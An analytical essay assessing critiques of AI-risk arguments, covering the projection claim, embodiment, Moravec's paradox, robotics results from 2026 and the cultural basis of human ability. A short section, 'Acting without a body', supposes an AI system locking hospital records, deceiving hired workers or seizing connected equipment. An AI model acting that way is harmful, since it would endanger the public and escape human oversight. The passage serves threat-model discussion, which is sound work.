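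MIRI still thought along these lines ten years later. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky described its mission as "just go do it", because civilisation did not seem to be making AI safe on its own. Muehlhauser said technical work attracted "higher-g thinkers" more easily than strategy did, and he wanted "literally the smartest people in the world" to work on both. *Reaching young math/compsci talent* says the institute recruited young mathematicians and programmers because it needed new mathematics and thought the ability to invent it declines with age. Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher who took part in the conversation, called the focus on the most intelligent people "a bit oversimplified". He pointed out that people have different skills, and doubted that mathematicians had the best ones for the job.

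The plan gave the leading role to people much like those who drew it up, but there were also reasons for it other than vanity. Few others were working on the problem, and Muehlhauser thought that engineers must build safety into a powerful AI from the start, as they do with autopilot software. Yudkowsky added that the AI did not have to come from "MIRI's basement", as long as its builders were worried enough. By April 2022 he had lost hope in any such effort. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes a post from that month, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, saying it was obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, which is how to give AI goals that are safe for people.

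Other members of the community also thought of themselves as unusually intelligent. About 1,600 people took LessWrong's 2013 survey, and those who reported an IQ averaged around 138, which is in the top 1% of the population. But only about a third reported one, and nobody checked the scores. People who know their IQ and want to share it have also probably done better than those who don't. The average is therefore a poor estimate of the members' ability, though the survey's inclusion of an IQ question suggests that they valued intelligence.

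### Charisma and the kidneys

Yudkowsky has long known of the objection that his idea of intelligence is only book smarts. In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, he complains that people hear the word, picture a chess grandmaster who can't get a date, and say that success takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain". His model of intelligence is any human being, and he uses the word to cover persuasion and invention as well as book learning. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, another supplement to the 2025 book, says that the relevant property is what separates humans from mice, rather than nerds from jocks. That property includes an orator's power to move a crowd and a soldier's aim.

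Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence is a good answer to the charge of bookishness because it isn't limited to the things mathematicians are good at. A machine that could charm people, run a company and design a drug would be powerful even if it had never played chess.

"The Power of Intelligence" does much less to answer the charge that rationalist writers pictured intelligence as solitary. It locates the power to reach the Moon inside a "grey wet lump" a few centimetres behind the eyes, but some 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, and none of them could have built the rocket alone. The essay's example of money makes this clearer. Yudkowsky says that humans imagined money into existence and that it exists because "we go on believing in it", but a currency that one person imagines becomes money only when other people accept it. His point that charisma comes from the brain, not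 the kidneys, shows that social skill is a mental ability, but it doesn't show that one brain could produce what many people achieve by using that ability on one another.

Yudkowsky could reply that he never said intelligence must belong to a single brain. The 2025 definition covers markets, and in 2013 he wrote of smarter-than-human "agencies" to include well-coordinated groups. The criticism that he pictures intelligence as solitary therefore applies to his examples and to the belief that a single machine could replace a scientific community, but not to his definitions.

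### Doubts from inside and nearby

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from readers who share many of the community's concerns. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Muehlhauser's response, which appears at the top of that post, conceded some of the complaints, especially those about the institute's past competence as an organisation. *Against the smarts fetish*, a post on the forum of the neighbouring effective altruism movement, argues that people there focus too much on intelligence compared with other traits, many of which are probably easier to improve than IQ.

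Others have questioned the link between intelligence and power. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* observes that the most powerful politicians are not the smartest people, partly because voters may not want a scheming maximiser in charge. Voters can more easily check that someone with plain, predictable virtues will serve their interests. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains until someone pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person alive. He adds that the same definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person in history. Patel thinks such people are powerful mainly because many others obey or trust them. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than one AI to outthink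 the world.

A commenter replied that people have to divide work because no one has every skill, whereas an AI might combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for other people. The commenter also imagined the dangerous AI working with thousands of nearly identical copies of itself.

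## How good is the evidence that researchers used themselves as the model?

Much of the evidence that AI researchers modelled intelligence on themselves comes from their own recollections, such as Newell's and Yudkowsky's. People can misremember why they chose a problem, or may never have known. Anthropologists, sociologists and psychologists have also studied researchers from outside. Some critics claim more than these studies support. They say the fear of superintelligence is itself a projection, in which clever people imagine a machine with their own ambitions or dread losing their rank to it.

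### What expert-system builders left out

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe began studying the builders of expert systems in the 1980s. Both her parents were computer scientists, so she had known others in the field since childhood. She spent 1987–88 at Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory, which had grown out of Feigenbaum's group, and later worked at the University of Pittsburgh. For about a decade, she sat in on meetings, watched people work and interviewed them.

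Forsythe's article *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993) reports that the builders used the word "work" for thinking through a problem and writing code. When they described what they did, they tended to leave out meetings, email, teaching, recruitment and keeping the computers running, although these took up much of the day.

They studied other people's work in a similar way. Most systems, like the lung program PUFF, drew on a single expert, and the engineers, usually graduate students, interviewed the expert instead of watching them work. A doctor explaining a diagnosis might forget to mention a nurse's remark that prompted it, much as the engineers forgot their own meetings. Forsythe thought such omissions helped explain why expert systems "fall off the knowledge cliff", meaning they perform well on familiar cases but fail abruptly on cases just outside their rules.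 The builders saw this as a purely technical problem.

Roy's 2004 student essay for an MIT course, *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, summarises what Forsythe found about the word "knowledge". The builders thought its meaning was obvious. They saw knowledge as something in experts' heads that novices lack and that holds everywhere. Social scientists would also have looked for it in how a hospital organises its wards and in habits nobody thinks to mention. Members of the Stanford group realised that doctors knew more than the rules in the group's programs, but assumed the rest was just more rules.

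Forsythe's fieldwork is the best outside evidence for the causal claim, because she found similar omissions in the builders' accounts of themselves and in their programs. Roy suggests instead that people came to think of knowledge as formal rules because the software they used every day accepted nothing else. This could explain what the builders thought about doctors, but not why they left meetings out when they described their own working day. However, people in many jobs describe their work by its most respected part. A surgeon, for example, will probably mention operations before paperwork. So the missing meetings don't necessarily show that the builders had a mistaken theory of the mind.

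Roy also objects that Forsythe's informants did not speak for the whole field. In 1993, the year of Forsythe's article, the AI researcher Randall Davis and two colleagues argued that any representation of knowledge is a stand-in for what it represents and embodies a particular view of reasoning. So some AI researchers already knew that their representations left things out. Forsythe also began her fieldwork three decades after the Logic Theorist, so she could not observe why Newell and Simon chose it. Her findings may not apply to current AI either. In *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl reports more recent fieldwork in computer-vision laboratories, where researchers develop models and assemble benchmark datasets, which is very different from interviewing a specialist.

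### A photocopier with a plan

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied people using a machine rather than people designing one. Her report *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) concerns a photocopier whose computerised help system had a plan for each type of copying job. The system inferred which step the user had reached from a few signals, such as a pressed button or a raised cover, and displayed the next instruction.

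Suchman filmed beginners using the copier in pairs, because two people working together naturally say what they are doing and why. She set out each session in columns that separated what the machine could detect from what only a human observer could see or hear, such as the users' questions, guesses and puzzled looks. Users sometimes thought they had made a mistake when they hadn't, and sometimes made a real mistake that went unnoticed because the machine treated it as a correct step in a different job.

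Suchman concluded that cognitive scientists had substituted plans for actions. In her best-known example, a canoeist plans a route through rapids but has to respond to the current once in the water. The plan helps the canoeist get into a good position, but it doesn't control each stroke.

Her study covered a small number of beginners and one copier with very few sensors. A help system that could hear its users might have avoided many of the failures, even if it still relied on plans. The study is good evidence that a plan alone is a poor guide to what someone is doing, but it doesn't show where the designers got their theory, which could have come from textbooks.

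One of Suchman's earlier films does show Allen Newell, a founder of AI, and another man struggling to make two-sided copies on a Xerox machine. Even if Newell and Simon did base their theory of problem-solving on an idea of themselves, that idea need not have matched how they behaved in practice.

### Minds described as computers

The sociologist Sherry Turkle came closer to asking researchers how they saw themselves. For *The Second Self* (1984), she interviewed more than 400 people, about half of them children, and spent time among the programmers and AI researchers at MIT, where she taught. She combined anthropological observation with long, open-ended interviews like those of a clinical psychologist.

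Turkle found people who used computers to understand their own minds. One MIT student described his mind as a collection of processors with no self in charge, an idea much like Minsky's society of agents. If he is typical, the influence ran from machines to people's views of themselves, whereas the critics say it ran the other way. But a researcher might first write a program based on how they think they reason, then come to see themselves as that kind of program, and so find the program even more convincing as a model of the mind. Turkle's interviews make this loop plausible, but she chose the most revealing conversations and didn't try to count how many researchers thought this way.

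Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed many of AI's founders and befriended several, wrote in her memoir that she admired in AI what she admired in herself, and that everybody else in the field did the same. This is the critics' charge, made by an insider who loved the field and had no wish to discredit it. But her account better explains why people with a high opinion of reasoning were attracted to AI than why they thought all intelligence worked like their own.

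### Fields that prize brilliance

If researchers' views of themselves shaped their theories, we would expect them to value raw intellectual talent. Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues measured how much academics value it in *Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines* (2015). They surveyed 1,820 academics, from graduate students to professors, in 30 fields at American universities. Respondents rated how much they agreed with statements such as one saying that top scholars in their field need an aptitude that can't be taught. Other statements put effort ahead of talent, and the researchers reversed those scores before averaging.

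Smithsonian Magazine's *Emphasizing Natural Brilliance Might Keep Women Away From Certain Fields* lists mathematics and philosophy among the fields that most emphasised brilliance, along with physics, economics and music composition. Cave notes that computer scientists emphasised it more than psychologists did. The samples for individual fields were fairly small, with 133 mathematicians, 58 philosophers and 47 computer scientists.

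Leslie and colleagues wanted to explain why women are scarce in some fields and not in others. They found that fields that prized brilliance awarded a smaller share of their doctorates to women, and that how much a field prized brilliance predicted the gaps better than its working hours, selectivity, or emphasis on systems over people. They argued that the cause was a stereotype that men are more likely than women to be brilliant.

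Ginther and Kahn, in *Comment on "Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines"*, attributed the gender differences to mathematics instead. They matched 28 of the fields to scores on the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. Before they added the scores, a field with a belief in brilliance one standard deviation stronger had a share of women 0.51 standard deviations lower. When they added each field's average mathematics score, average verbal score and the ratio of the two, that difference shrank to 0.16 and was no longer statistically significant.

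In *Response to Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions”*, Cimpian and Leslie objected that this model exceeded the recommended limits for collinearity more than a hundredfold. Collinearity means that some of the explanatory variables nearly determine one another, so a regression can't reliably separate their effects. Here, the mathematics and verbal scores determine their ratio. Ginther and Kahn had also tried a version that left out the ratio and gave more weight to fields with more respondents. In that version, the effect of belief was −0.32, compared with −0.55 before they added any test scores. The −0.32 effect was not significant either, but a sample of 28 fields could easily miss a real effect of that size.

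Both sides accept that fields differ in how much they prize innate ability, the finding that matters most for the causal claim. Later surveys partly support it. Meyer, Cimpian and Leslie (2015), in *Women are underrepresented in fields where success is believed to require brilliance*, found that fields that laypeople think require brilliance also have fewer women. The student survey *Beliefs in “Brilliance” and Belonging Uncertainty in Male and Female STEM Students* covered several science and engineering fields and again found that belief in brilliance was strongest in physics and mathematics. But students in nearly all the fields were more likely to reject than accept the statements about brilliance, so the professors' attitude may not be common among people starting out.

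None of this shows what academics think brilliance consists of. A composer and a mathematician can agree that their work takes a rare gift but mean different gifts. Philosophers also prize brilliance, yet some of them are among the fiercest critics of the idea that thinking is symbol manipulation. *Exploring the Prototypical Definitions of Intelligent Engineers* is more relevant because it asked engineering students in Ireland and Sweden what an intelligent engineer is like. To test the causal claim properly, a survey would have to ask the same AI researchers what makes them good at their jobs and what would make a machine intelligent, then check whether the answers match.

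### Four versions of the projection claim

Cave's version begins with Aristotle, who argued that people with more reason are born to rule and that anyone without it is "a slave by nature". European colonisers later used a similar argument to justify taking other people's land. During the First World War, American psychologists tested the intelligence of 1.75 million army recruits, and Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results to rank what he took to be races. His work contributed to much stricter immigration laws, though he later admitted that the analysis was baseless.

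According to Cave, people raised in a culture that treats superior intelligence as a right to rule will naturally expect superior machines to enslave them. He thinks this also explains the AI scholar Kate Crawford's 2016 observation that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence were "affluent white men". If such men owe their position to a belief that the clever deserve to rule, a cleverer machine would force them to give up either the position or the belief. Cave suggests that people outside this elite may worry less, because others who claim to be superior already oppress them.

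Crawford mainly argued that people should pay attention to the harm that biased software was already doing, for example in policing and hiring. That harm is real whatever anyone's motive for worrying about superintelligence. McCorduck was more personal. When alarmed articles and books about AI multiplied in the mid-2010s, she joked to friends that the men writing them had always been the smartest on the block and couldn't bear the competition. She also noticed that very few women wrote about AI this way.

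The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang thought technologists who warned about AI were describing their own companies. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang points out that a business that pursues growth at any cost and destroys its competitors behaves much like this AI, and that its executives rarely ask whether the goal is good. His version of the projection claim is therefore about groups rather than a solitary genius.

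The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the projected trait is a desire for dominance. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he accused writers on AI risk of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto the idea of intelligence. People evolved by competing with one another, so intelligence and ambition often go together in humans, but engineers could build a machine that solves problems without wanting to dominate anyone.

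Pinker's point is a good reply to films about robots that resent their masters, but a weaker one to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who agree that intelligence doesn't imply any particular goal. They argue that a machine with no interest in dominance might still seek resources and resist being switched off, because both would help with almost any goal.

Chiang's comparison can also make the danger more believable. If real companies keep doing profitable things that harm people, then capable systems with badly chosen goals already exist. The colonial history that Cave describes can also be read in two ways. In *The War of the Worlds* (1898), H. G. Wells compared the Martian invasion to the destruction of the Tasmanians by European settlers. A reader could take this as guilt projected onto aliens, or as a reasonable lesson from what happened when a people with stronger weapons wanted someone else's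 land. As Pinker would say, the lesson may not apply to machines, because the settlers had human motives.

At least one eminent thinker, Douglas Hofstadter, has openly described AI as a threat to what he valued about minds. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls a 2014 meeting at Google where Hofstadter told engineers that he was terrified. A program that composed convincing imitations of Chopin had shaken him years earlier. He feared that creativity and emotion would turn out to be easy to mechanise, which would make the human minds he most revered seem shallow. This is close to what McCorduck had in mind, but Hofstadter feared losing his belief in human depth, which a person could fear without expecting machines to kill anyone.

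### Eugenics and the seven movements

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue more broadly in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) that seven overlapping movements inherited the ideals of 20th-century eugenics. The acronym stands for these movements, which include rationalism, effective altruism and transhumanism, the effort to improve human abilities through technology. They also argue that the same ideals motivate both the people racing to build AGI and many of those who warn about it. One link they cite is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of the British Eugenics Society.

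Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), replied that the label lumps together people who disagree on important questions. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already objected to earlier versions of the TESCREAL argument, pointing out that left-wing thinkers have long held many of the same hopes for technology.

The link to eugenics goes beyond shared history. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for intelligence, and estimates that choosing the best of ten might add about 11.5 IQ points. Defenders can reply that parental choice is very different from the forced sterilisations eugenicists once promoted, and critics can answer that voluntary selection would still rank possible people by intelligence. This ethical dispute is serious, but Bostrom presents embryo selection as one of several routes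 to greater intelligence, and his argument about machines would be the same without it.

An idea's origin among eugenicists also does not by itself show that the idea is wrong. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and Karl Pearson, another eugenicist, developed it, but anyone can check that it works. Leslie and colleagues used their methods to study why women and African Americans are underrepresented in some fields.

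Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't rely on this history. They say engineers can't properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can specify the conditions in which it should work. They recommend building systems for well-defined tasks instead. Many people who worry about superintelligence could accept that advice, including some in the movements that Gebru and Torres criticise.

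### Who worries about AI

Treating a suspected motive as a refutation would be the genetic fallacy. But we can test the projection claim. If the fear of superintelligence mainly reflects an elite's anxiety about its rank, people outside the elite should worry less.

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans surveyed were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026). That is too large a share of a national sample to be only an affluent minority. But the question itself suggested the threat to respondents, and "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give. The figure shows that the worry is widespread, but not how strongly people feel it or how much they think about it.

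Older surveys suggest that elites are less wary of AI than other people. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. They found that 57% of college graduates supported developing AI, compared with 29% of people with a high-school education or less. Support was 59% among people with household incomes above $100,000 and 33% among those below $30,000. It was also higher among men (47%) than women (35%), and among people with computer science or programming experience (58%) than those without (31%). We would expect each of these gaps to be reversed if privileged men felt most threatened.

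The Pew Research Center found a similar pattern in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It reported that 51% of the public was more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15% of AI experts. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years.

Neither survey's figures are specifically about human survival. Someone might oppose AI because they worry about their job or their child's homework, without ever thinking about superintelligence. To test the prediction directly, we would need answers to a question like Quinnipiac's, broken down by sex, income and education. Still, the existing figures make it hard to believe that fear of AI comes from wealth and technical expertise.

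Cave could reply that the worry began with the elite and spread to everyone else. He traces Western stories of rebellious machines from Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", to the *Terminator* films, and these had enormous audiences. He also attributes the fear to a whole culture, which fits a widespread worry better than his suggestion about the elite does. But if widespread fear and fear limited to the elite would both confirm the theory, the polls can't support it. Comparing countries with different histories of ranking people by intelligence would be more informative, although such countries also differ in wealth, trust in government and the films people watch.

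The desire to remain the cleverest could just as easily lead someone to deny the danger. A proud mathematician might insist that no machine will ever match real insight, and a proud engineer might be sure of controlling whatever the laboratory builds. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and all three have long been considered brilliant. Their status can't explain why Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could cause human extinction while LeCun has called the idea that it will take over the world preposterous.

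## Does intelligence need a body?

The founders of AI began with tasks that need almost no contact with the physical world. Whatever their motives, they may have left out something essential to intelligence, which according to the embodied account depends on having a body that acts in the world. If that account is right, a machine that only reads and writes could never become intelligent, let alone superintelligent.

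### Skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who taught at MIT in the mid-1960s, made the best-known case that intelligence needs a body in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He noticed that computers did best at abilities people had thought uniquely human, such as logic, and badly at ones we share with animals, such as recognising patterns. Simon had similarly expected engineers to automate "a flexible central nervous system" long before flexible senses and limbs. Dreyfus asked what would follow if the work of the nervous system depended on the limbs.

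People who learn to drive or dance start by following rules, slowly and awkwardly. Later they stop thinking about the rules. Dreyfus thought that by then the body had acquired a readiness to respond that was never a set of rules, rather than learning to follow the rules faster and unconsciously. In one of his examples, someone waves a hand at random and happens to touch something. They can repeat the movement without knowing any geometry. A physicist could describe the movement in equations, but the equations play no part in producing it. *Interview with Hubert Dreyfus* (1996) summarises a five-step model of skill that he later developed with his brother Stuart, in which rules help beginners, who must move beyond them to become experts.

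Dreyfus thought perception was a skill of the same kind. If you reach for water and drink milk by mistake, at first you taste neither. Once you realise it's milk, you can tell whether it's fresh or sour. You make sense of the details through your expectation of the whole, whereas the programs of the time had to build up from fixed details.

Dreyfus argued that symbolic AI can't have bodily skills, even if the rule-following computer has wheels and a mechanical arm. But he saw no reason in principle why engineers couldn't build an embodied agent from parts sufficiently like a person's. His boldest claim was that pattern recognition is a bodily skill on which all intelligent behaviour rests, so that artificial intelligence is possible only if an artificial embodied agent is.

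*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, quotes Newell's admission that AI researchers' replies to Hubert Dreyfus had "simply not engaged this issue". The paper accepts that neural networks escape the objection to symbolic AI, because they learn from examples without a theory of the subject. But networks also have to generalise, and the paper asks what makes one generalisation more reasonable than another. Legg and Hutter attribute people's agreement on how to continue a number sequence to a preference for simplicity. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suspected that such agreement comes from having similar brains, needs and bodies, and that a network might need a humanlike body, one that could be injured, to learn from experience to generalise as people do.

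### A robot that avoids and wanders

Rodney Brooks, who thought AI's founders had overrated what educated men find difficult, tried to build useful behaviour from the bottom up. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recalls that most AI researchers at the time divided a robot's control system into sensing, planning and execution. Brooks objected that such a robot can't do anything until every part is finished. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), he divided the control system by behaviour instead, and made each layer a complete system that could run without the ones above it.

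The bottom layer keeps the robot from hitting things. Twelve sonar sensors measure the distance to nearby objects. One module treats each object as if it were pushing the robot away with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, then adds up these forces. If the total is large enough, another module drives the robot away. A separate module stops the robot whenever something is directly ahead.

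The next layer makes the robot wander by choosing a new heading about every ten seconds. A module called Avoid treats the heading as a pull and adds it to the pushes that the bottom layer has already calculated. The result temporarily replaces the bottom layer's own escape command, so the two layers don't send the motors conflicting commands.

Suppose the heading pulls the robot straight ahead with strength 2. An object one metre ahead pushes it back with strength 1, and an object two metres to the left pushes it right with strength 1/4. The total is 1 ahead and 1/4 to the right, so the robot moves about 14 degrees to the right of its chosen heading. If the wandering layer stops sending commands, the escape command takes effect again.

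No module in Brooks's robot has a full model of the room or decides what the whole robot should do. But the bottom layer keeps a rough map of the obstacles around it, and Brooks considered map-making crucial for the layers he planned to add. At this stage, then, he wasn't rejecting models of the world altogether. He also worked on the principle, citing Simon, that complex behaviour may simply reflect a complex environment.

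Brooks's robot spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room. It hit nothing while avoiding obstacles, although Brooks admitted that the moving ones had been "careful to move slowly". Two people could herd it through a doorway. Brooks had planned to use cameras for an exploring layer, but the vision software wasn't ready, so he used sonar instead. Sonar errors sometimes placed a goal behind a wall, where the goal's pull and the wall's push nearly cancelled out. The robot then stood still until another module detected that it was idle and began the search for a new goal. Brooks had not yet built the planned layers for reasoning about objects and changing the world. His robot is good evidence that a machine can get around a room without a central planner, but it doesn't show that the same design could plan a journey or prove a theorem.

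### Moravec's paradox and its critics

The pattern that Dreyfus had noticed is usually called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He argued that animals have been perceiving and moving for so long that evolution has made humans superb at both, without effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and seems hard only because we haven't yet mastered it. If he was right, AI's founders had mistaken a recent and poorly developed human ability for the core of intelligence.

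Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), replies that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for AI. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them and ignore those that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs.

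The choice of which tasks to discuss can make difficulty for people and difficulty for AI look inversely related even if they are unrelated. Suppose there are eight tasks, two for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. Across all eight, the two kinds of difficulty are uncorrelated. If we keep only the four tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, the correlation is a perfect −1.

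Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired, such as one that planned how to stack blocks, worked only in closed domains with fully specified rules. Reasoning about open-ended problems takes common sense, which is supposed to be hard for AI, so there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that is easy for computers.

This objection is strong against the paradox as a general law but weaker against Moravec's original comparison, which concerned particular abilities. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for the research group Epoch AI, defends that comparison as historically accurate. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

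Erdil amends the explanation. The connections in a human brain would take about 100 terabytes to store, and the human genome holds less than one gigabyte, so evolution can't have encoded a billion years of experience directly in the brain. At most it could specify the brain's general design, some instincts and a way of learning. Erdil argues that a skill will be hard to automate if it evolved long ago and being better at it gave animals a large advantage. Such skills look easy because people vary little in them. Mathematicians, by contrast, differ enormously in how much good research they produce, which suggests that evolution has done little to perfect mathematical research skills.

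Erdil predicted from this that AI would take over mathematical reasoning, programming and some kinds of art before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. The forecast has done well so far, but the supply of training data could also explain why. The internet contains vast amounts of text and code and very few recordings of what a plumber's hands do. Erdil counts the supply of data as a separate factor from evolution.

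AI's recent successes in mathematics fit Narayanan's view better than they might seem. He suggested that AI does well in chess because it gets immediate and accurate feedback, whereas nobody can give it such feedback on millions of legal arguments. AI can also get this kind of feedback in mathematics, because a computer can check formal proofs. But Narayanan's description of scientific research as still far from solved looks more dated, at least for mathematics.

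### What language models changed

Dreyfus thought researchers were unlikely to make further progress towards a machine that could transcribe whatever a person said. Phones now do this, though they have no body in his sense. Language models are a more serious problem for the view that intelligence needs a body. They are neural networks that learn mainly by predicting text, and most have no limbs or sense of touch. Erdil noted in 2024 that many could read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about them. Current models write and reason well, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades.

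This refutes the claim that all intelligent behaviour requires a body. Language models can also continue a sequence or a conversation in a way people find reasonable, which Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought might require a humanlike body.

A defender of the embodied account could reply that the models learned from people who have bodies. Someone who wrote that a cup was too hot to hold had once burned their fingers. That may well explain where the models got their sense of what is reasonable, and perhaps no such text could exist in a world without bodies. But it also means that a machine can acquire that sense from text, without having a body. One could still say that the models don't really understand heat, but an argument about danger depends mainly on what they can do rather than on what they experience or understand.

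Dreyfus was right about how machines would learn these skills. He said nobody could write down the rules of ordinary conversation, and nobody did so for language models. The computer follows exact rules when it multiplies a network's weights, but those are rules of arithmetic, not rules about everyday objects such as cups.

### Robots in late 2026

In September 2026 the Californian company Figure published the results of a test of humanoid robots in 30 homes they had never entered. The robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed or fold towels. They completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

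腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that a tidying trial counted as a success only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys without a person intervening for safety. The homes and objects were new to the robots, but their software had trained on all three chores elsewhere. If the outcomes were independent, a robot with a 56% chance of completing each chore would complete all three about 18% of the time. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, sees a substantial gap between such demonstrations and dependable housework.

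Figure also tested a version of the software that had the same training on the chores but had not first learned from the company's large dataset of human behaviour. It succeeded only 9% of the time. This suggests that housework has been so hard for robots in large part because of a shortage of data. Like language models, these robots learned from people who already had the skill.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assessed robots on 14 tasks in February. The table gives some of its findings.

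| Task | Best reported result | Stage in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Handling goods in warehouses | Over 99% reliable | Commercial use |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | About 95% accurate, at a quarter of human speed | Laboratory |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% success | Laboratory |
| Folding harder items, such as jeans | 75% success | Laboratory |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Only fragments of the task | Early research |

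Robots did best where people could control the surroundings or where small errors didn't matter. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. The simplest evolutionary explanation, that older abilities are harder to reproduce, doesn't fit this well, because animals moved around long before any of them had hands, yet robots find their way more reliably than they handle objects. But engineers can make moving around easier with wheels or propellers, and they have no comparable shortcut for hands.

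Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) likewise describes the biggest challenge in robotics as doing even a simple task in a new place or with new objects, rather than agility. In a late 2025 contest on 50 simulated household tasks, the winning team, Robot Learning Collective, fully completed only 12.4% of its test runs. Frandino (2026) reports in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* that a San Francisco company already offers home cleaning by humanoid robots.

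### Acting without a body

Some dangerous plans, such as locking a hospital's patient records, involve no physical work. To make a pathogen or build a weapon, a system without a body would need laboratories, machines or people. It might hire workers, deceive them, or take control of equipment already connected to a computer. Each of these steps takes time and gives somebody a chance to notice or refuse. The lack of a body therefore affects how fast and by what means such a system could act, but it is weak evidence of how intelligent the system is.

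Today's robots would be a slow substitute for people. Rivière and Denain found that they typically take three to ten times as long as a person, and suggested that a robot can compensate by working 20 hours a day. At those speeds, it would do two to seven hours of human work a day, which is less than one ordinary shift. But a system that can pay or persuade people doesn't have to wait for better robots. Robots' limitations matter most to a plan that has to work without people, for instance to keep power stations running after a catastrophe.

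Those limitations may not last. Narayanan warns that Moravec's paradox gives false comfort about robots, because people once made the same argument about computer vision. But around 2012, programs suddenly became much better at recognising objects, using ideas that researchers had largely worked out by the 1980s and graphics chips that made the ideas practical.

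## How much of human ability comes from culture and groups?

People who write about AI risk often compare humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet humans dominate the planet and the survival of chimpanzees depends on humans. If somewhat better brains gave humans so much power, machines with better minds than ours might gain similar power over us. Bostrom makes the same comparison with gorillas in the preface to *Superintelligence*. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes the chimpanzee comparison as the usual evidence for expecting sudden jumps in AI, because our ancestors went from ape-like abilities to art and science in a short time by evolutionary standards.

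The argument assumes that humans owe their power to better individual minds. According to the social account, human ability comes largely from learning from others and from accumulated culture. Turing suggested something similar when he wrote that the human community as a whole searches for new techniques.

### Explorers without a recipe

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that much of human ability comes from culture, partly through stories of lost European explorers. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people made flour from a fern called nardoo, which contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1 unless the cook prepares the fern properly. Burke and Wills ate plenty of nardoo but skipped some of the preparation steps, and both died. King survived because the Yandruwandha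 took him in.

The explorers' brains were as good as those of the people around them, but the explorers lacked a recipe that earlier generations had worked out, perhaps without anyone knowing why each step mattered. The story is weaker evidence about what an intelligent newcomer could learn in ten years, because the explorers were starving and had only weeks to experiment. Henrich also picked cases in which the newcomers failed.

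In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that humans pulled ahead of other primates by sharing innovations. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) applies the point to machines. If human success comes from people pooling what they know, an AI that outthinks any one person has not yet matched what people can do together.

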